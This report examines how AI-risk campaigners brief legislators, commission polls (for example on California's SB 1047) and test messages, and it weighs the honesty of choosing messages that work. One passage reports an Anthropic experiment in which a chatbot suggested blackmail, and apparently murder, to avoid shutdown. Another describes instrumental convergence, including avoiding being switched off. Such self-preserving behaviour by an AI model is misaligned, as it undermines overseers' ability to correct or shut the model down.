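### Accounts of briefing legislators

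Campaigners have put the extinction argument directly to legislators and reported the results, but they have a stake in the briefings working. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez, describes meetings with members of both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. Most of the lawmakers knew little about AI beyond occasional chatbot use. One in three publicly backed the campaign.

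García Martínez advises opening with the CAIS statement and its list of signatories rather than the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask an unfamiliar lobbyist to prove that claim. When parliamentarians object that company bosses are hyping their products, García Martínez points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares.

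This seems at odds with Engagious's finding that executives' warnings didn't persuade conservatives. Legislators may care more about credentials than voters do, or scientists may be more believable than executives. Another opening might have won just as many signatures. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, but nobody assigned the variations at random.

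Politeness makes informal feedback harder to interpret. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that an argument is stupid, so García Martínez looks for actions, such as signing the campaign statement or introducing a colleague. *Cheat sheet*, a guide to lobbying legislators on AI risk, recommends testing new arguments on legislative staff, who are more candid, and warns against reading too much into a few conversations.

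*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. Its two writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. About 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. This figure may overstate the briefing's effect, because politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have signed if ControlAI had only emailed them the statement, as others did.

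The statement's wording also makes the signatures better evidence of support for regulation than of belief that AI could cause extinction. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders have called extinction risk a global priority, which a politician can accept without sharing their view. It then asserts that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

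### AI researchers

Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 about their views on AI risk. Gates reported that machine-learning researchers preferred safety writings aimed at people like themselves to more philosophical ones. The writings they preferred were usually technical and written by other machine-learning researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites this finding and also tests whether such writings change experts' beliefs.

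Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI misuse that did not mention human-level AI or existential risk.

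Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no text clearly outperformed the others. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Hoes and Gilardi found an effect in the public of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and an effect of that size would probably go undetected in groups this small. So Field has not shown that experts are harder to persuade than the public.

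Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, and Field suggests that experts respond better to views with expert backing than to alarming scenarios. That fits Gates's finding, but the texts also differed in tone and argument, so Russell's reputation may not be why his excerpt was the most convincing.

Field's other explanation for scepticism is unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation is weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already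 worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

The experts' doubts look more technical than the public's. Forty-two percent of Field's experts agreed that human-level AI was too far away to worry about, 37% that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. The public's most common objection to the CAIS statement was that other problems matter more. Some of the contrast may come from the method, because the public wrote down their own reasons, while the experts rated statements that Field had drawn from Gates's interviews.

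### The Harvard event

A public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026 offers some evidence about an educated audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 attendees answered the same survey before and after the event.

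After the event, attendees put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, at 56.9% on average, up from 50.5%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The averages are rough because attendees chose from seven ranges, like the button users in the AI Impacts survey. Agreement with the CAIS statement was already 93% before the event, so it had little room to rise.

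Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The experts had not started with noticeably higher estimates, so they had room to raise them. The most natural explanation is that they had heard Soares's arguments before and had already decided what to make of them. People counted as experts if they considered themselves very familiar with arguments about AI risk, whether or not they worked on AI or held any power over it. Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only after the event, so people whose minds had just changed may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

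The survey had no control group, and attendees may have felt pressure to move towards the speaker's view, although they answered anonymously. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the matched results. The speaker also co-wrote the paper. The shift among newcomers is still plausible, but the event is weak evidence about what would persuade a sceptical official or researcher.

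### Do elites need different arguments?

The evidence doesn't show that the same arguments persuade both elites and the public, because none of these studies randomly assigned the same set of arguments to people in both groups and compared which worked best. There are reasons to expect some differences, since AI researchers have technical objections and politicians need a reason they can repeat to constituents. But campaigners can't predict from these reasons alone how such an experiment would turn out.

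Such tests are possible. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 state legislators, each on 4 bills chosen at random from 16 real ones. ControlAI could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to open with the CAIS signatories or the Hugging Face incident, then compare how many politicians signed after each opening.

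Without that kind of design, it is hard to learn from even a successful briefing. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a closed-door session for lawmakers with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. If such a session changed lawmakers' minds, nobody could tell whether the famous scientist or the real incident had persuaded them.

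Small samples would still limit what a randomised test could show. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians in a little more than a year. If 200 meetings were split evenly between two openings, the margin of error on the difference in sign-up rates would be about 14 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large difference. Emailing one of two messages to each of the 7,300 state legislators would reduce the margin to less than 3 points, but researchers would again be measuring only clicks.

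## How have campaigners used the results?

Campaigners have rarely waited for tests that large. Since 2023 they have run or commissioned their own studies, some to choose what to tell the public and others to show legislators that the public already agrees with them. Choosing a slogan requires evidence about which wording persuades people, while legislators need to know what voters think when nobody is trying to persuade them.

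### Early tests by pause campaigners

The Campaign for AI Safety was a small group that wanted a moratorium on more capable AI. In 2023 its founder, Nik Samoylov, used surveys to test narratives and billboards, hoping to produce a handbook on how to talk about existential risk. *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, an item in the Ben's Bites newsletter, reports that "dangerous AI" resonated more with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" worked better with Democrats. The item summarises a critic's account and gives no sample size. The difference between the parties may be due to chance, because there were several phrases and groups to compare.

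In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asked 300 Americans on Prolific whether AI labs should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Participants then saw a news item about the dangers of AI and answered again. On average, "yes" rose from 24% to 39%, "maybe" fell from 37% to 34%, and "no" fell from 39% to 27%. Support for a government moratorium if the labs did not act rose from 22% to 35%.

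The study had no comparison group, and some participants could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. One of the two most effective items was a CNN interview titled "Stuart Russell on why A.I. experiments must be paused", and 54% of the people who saw it thought afterwards that labs should pause. A Fox News item lowered support. But each survey had about 50 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points and the ranking of news items means little.

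A reader of the results questioned the sample size and pointed out that Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated. The observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, but this doesn't address the objection about who took part.

Even after the news items, participants were less likely to support a pause than respondents to a YouGov poll that month, 57% of whom supported one without being given any arguments. The "maybe" option probably explains much of the gap. A campaigner could truthfully report the observatory's final result as 39% in favour, or as 73% in favour or open to the idea.

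### The AI Policy Institute

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) to advocate oversight of AI and prevent catastrophe. AIPI launched in August 2023 with the YouGov poll that found 70% agreement with the CAIS statement. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) also reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development, 8% wanted to speed it up, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

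The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is open about the purpose of its polls. Its August 2024 press release, *Poll*, describes a need to "gauge and shape public opinion" and gives AIPI's core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI. AIPI has therefore decided in advance what its polls should show. The numbers may still be accurate, and readers can judge the wording because AIPI publishes its questionnaires, but they can't tell whether it would publish a poll with the opposite result. A sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, builds support for the policies.

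### Six polls on one Californian bill

In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, by state Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to make safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them in some cases if the model caused harm. Between May and September, supporters and opponents produced at least six polls on the bill.

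The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the first poll and found 77% support. AIPI found 59% support and 20% opposition in July, then 65% support and 25% opposition on 4–5 August. Both AIPI polls surveyed 1,000 people and had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 6-point rise in support could be due to chance.

A week later the polling firm Bold Decision found 28% for the bill and 46% against (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted this result just before the final votes. In September the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran a poll whose questions Colson had written with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62% for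 and 25% against.

Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the July questionnaire, so it is possible to compare three of the questions closely:

| Poll (2024) | What the bill would do | Supporters' case | Opponents' case | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI's wording, July | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they skipped "appropriate precautions" | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | "Fear mongering"; red tape; companies leave; small developers suffer most | 59% | 20% |
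| Bold Decision's wording, August | Create an agency; fine "small startup companies" that ignore "state bureaucrats" | None | "Burdensome" rules drive out investment and jobs | 28% | 46% |
| Joint wording, September | Require safety protocols and audits; create a state board; allow lawsuits | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | Power concentrates within the AI industry; open-source AI suffers | 62% | 25% |

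The August question doesn't mention safety, the purpose of the bill. It also came right after a question containing the claim that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Garrison Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, pointed out that the $100 million threshold was above the estimated training cost of any known model, which makes "small startup companies" an odd example. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener called it a "push poll" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

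Strictly speaking, a push poll is a mass phone campaign disguised as a survey. Bold Decision questioned a normal sample of 1,005 likely voters, so the poll's wording could have directly swayed very few people. The effect on everyone else came from the headline figure, which reached Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber published the full results.

AIPI's July question gave both sides but was not perfectly even-handed, because "fear mongering" is an accusation and respondents who dislike it may side with the accused. The September result is better evidence because Ball helped write the question. Each author had a reason to strike out the other's loaded phrases, and neither could easily disown the question after seeing the answers. The joint question also told respondents about the new state regulator, as Bold Decision's had, and put the opponents' argument first. Support barely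 differed from July, which suggests that AIPI's earlier wording had not inflated it much.

The joint poll also shows how easily these opinions shifted. When a question gave a longer list of objections and asked respondents which side's arguments they agreed with, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. When the question named prominent people on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. Most voters were probably forming a view of SB 1047 as they read about it.

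Small changes in wording mattered on other questions too. Bold Decision found that 51% thought the federal level was best for AI safety policy, while 25% preferred the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. Both results can be accurate, because someone may prefer a federal law but still want a state law if there is no federal one.

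AIPI used its August poll to oppose amendments that Anthropic had proposed, and Colson called the result an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger bill. The poll was weak support for that claim, because few of the voters can have known about the provisions. Legislators still amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's concerns, then passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September. The polls were only one of the pressures on him. Pelosi and eight Democratic members of Congress had opposed the bill, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly hired a lobbyist to seek a veto. There is no evidence that the Chamber's poll swayed him. In AIPI's July survey, 47% of voters said that their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, so the majority in favour posed little electoral threat.

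### Polls in Washington and the midterms

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. A week later Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology, published an Echelon Insights poll of 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) presents the poll as one of three reasons for the Senate to remove the ban.

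In that poll, 59% opposed the ban, while 81% agreed that because AI brings risks as well as excitement, "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement includes an argument against the ban, so 59% is the better estimate of opposition. The poll also asked about sexualised AI content and children's safety online, and few voters would favour less protection on either.

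The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder. The essay credits a bipartisan revolt and does not link the vote to any poll. *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, says the think tank's polls in June, September and November 2025 found overwhelming opposition to overriding state laws. In December an executive order nevertheless set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

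AIPI asked about this again in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them do so indefinitely. AIPI adds the last two figures and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent could add the first two and conclude that 66% would accept federal rules in place of state ones. Both totals include the 50% who chose the middle option, which supports neither a ban without federal rules nor indefinite state regulation.

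In the same report, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. Publishing the range is better practice than choosing the highest figure, but the framings describe different proposals, from national-security testing to mandatory standards, so the range reflects differences in policy as well as wording. The question on local data centres allows a cleaner comparison. Support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with "guardrails". However, the guardrails combined protection against extreme risks with retraining for workers, so it is unclear which of these persuaded people.

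The alternatives a poll offers matter just as much when it asks about halting AI development. Only 21% of AIPI's respondents chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when they could choose mandatory standards instead. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported in September that 68% backed a bill combining a pause with a ban on superintelligence. The Hugging Face incident came between the two polls and may have changed opinion, but the difference in options could produce a large gap by itself.

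Sponsors have aimed some polls at particular politicians. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), whose title refers to "battleground voters", covers 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Georgia, Michigan and North Carolina. Shortly before the November midterms, the communications firm Bryson Gillette released a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey defined such AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion.

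Bryson Gillette is not neutral, since its staff page lists AI safety among its clients' causes and the Future of Life Institute published its autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*. The survey nonetheless covered benefits as well as risks. In it, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to. Still, 64% thought that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that they could control it.

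Independent pollsters have found similar majorities, so sponsorship alone can't explain these results. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The Bryson Gillette figures can't support Mousicos's suggestion that fear of AI might steer the midterms, because people who oppose superintelligence won't necessarily vote on the issue. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, observed that neither party was willing to exploit the public's mistrust of AI companies before the election.

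### Paid videos

Other campaigners try to change public opinion instead of reporting it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required its dozen or so video creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million.

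Video creators can test messages on real behaviour by seeing which titles attract clicks. Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown, flopped at first. Spartz found a further detail in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video later got 10 million views. The new title may well have caused the surge, although YouTube's recommendations can also revive a video. But views, like the legislators' clicks, measure only attention, and a more shocking title may leave viewers with a distorted idea of the experiment.

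### Is it honest to choose the message that works?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has criticised such methods since 2023. According to Ben's Bites, she argues that safety groups test and target messages to manipulate the public into accepting a fringe idea and severe legal restrictions. In Techdirt's *2024*, she added that the movement is not grassroots, because a few billionaires associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, fund it heavily.

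The funding is a good reason to distrust claims that the campaigns arose spontaneously, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false or that the public's worries are artificial. The other side has wealthy backers too, including a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The charge of manipulation fits some practices better than others. For example, someone who signs a petition against "dangerous AI" may have scams or faked videos in mind. If the campaign counts the signature as support for a moratorium on training advanced models, it has misled both the signer and the legislator who receives the petition.

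After the Social Change Lab's study ranked extinction last, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a narrower objection in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He compares these organisations to the oil companies that, in his account, spread fear of nuclear power and so prolonged deadly air pollution.

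That comparison shows how much harm an exaggerated fear can do, but not that any particular fear about AI is exaggerated. Ng's point about data centres is stronger. He argues that they are very efficient for the work they do and that the public already thinks they are worse for the environment than they are. If he is right, a group that campaigns on environmental harm because the message tested well, without checking the facts, is spreading a falsehood, even if its other fears about AI are sincere. The same standard applies to opponents of regulation, such as the Chamber with its message about startups facing huge fines, and to companies that use research like Teneo's to choose arguments in favour of AI.

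Campaigners reply that people can sincerely worry about several things and start with the most familiar. This is plausible, since Rethink Priorities found that Americans who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. The script Engagious recommends begins with jobs and children but ends with catastrophe, so listeners hear the whole case. A campaign that left out catastrophe would be harder to defend.

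*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for starting with familiar harms, and one line in it would confirm Ng's suspicions: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." This means that campaigners can work with people who don't share their beliefs, as coalitions often do, and it is honest as long as the partners know what they are supporting. One commenter on the essay would join a movement against AI's visible harms but not one devoted solely to extinction risk. Such a person would have reason to feel used if the movement against visible harms turned out to be run by the one focused on extinction.

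The essay's evidence that familiar harms mobilise more people is mixed. It compares about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest, and the petitioners had a specific local project to stop. The essay also argues that narrow concerns can lead to broad laws, as when a British teenager's death helped bring about the Online Safety Act. But that law still deals with online harm, and the essay concedes it is unproven that concern about familiar harms would lead to rules for the most advanced AI.

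Some safety advocates prefer to state the main fear outright. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, tells strangers in bars and Ubers, "I think we might all die," and finds that they want to hear more. But they may be curious without agreeing, and he could easily forget the people who change the subject. ControlAI's signatures from parliamentarians are better evidence that talk of extinction doesn't necessarily scare off politicians, though nobody has compared this approach with a softer opening. Candour also has a practical advantage, even if it doesn't win more people over. Supporters who joined to protect children from chatbots may be satisfied with a law on chatbots, whereas those who joined out of fear of losing control of AI have a reason to keep pressing for rules on the most powerful systems.
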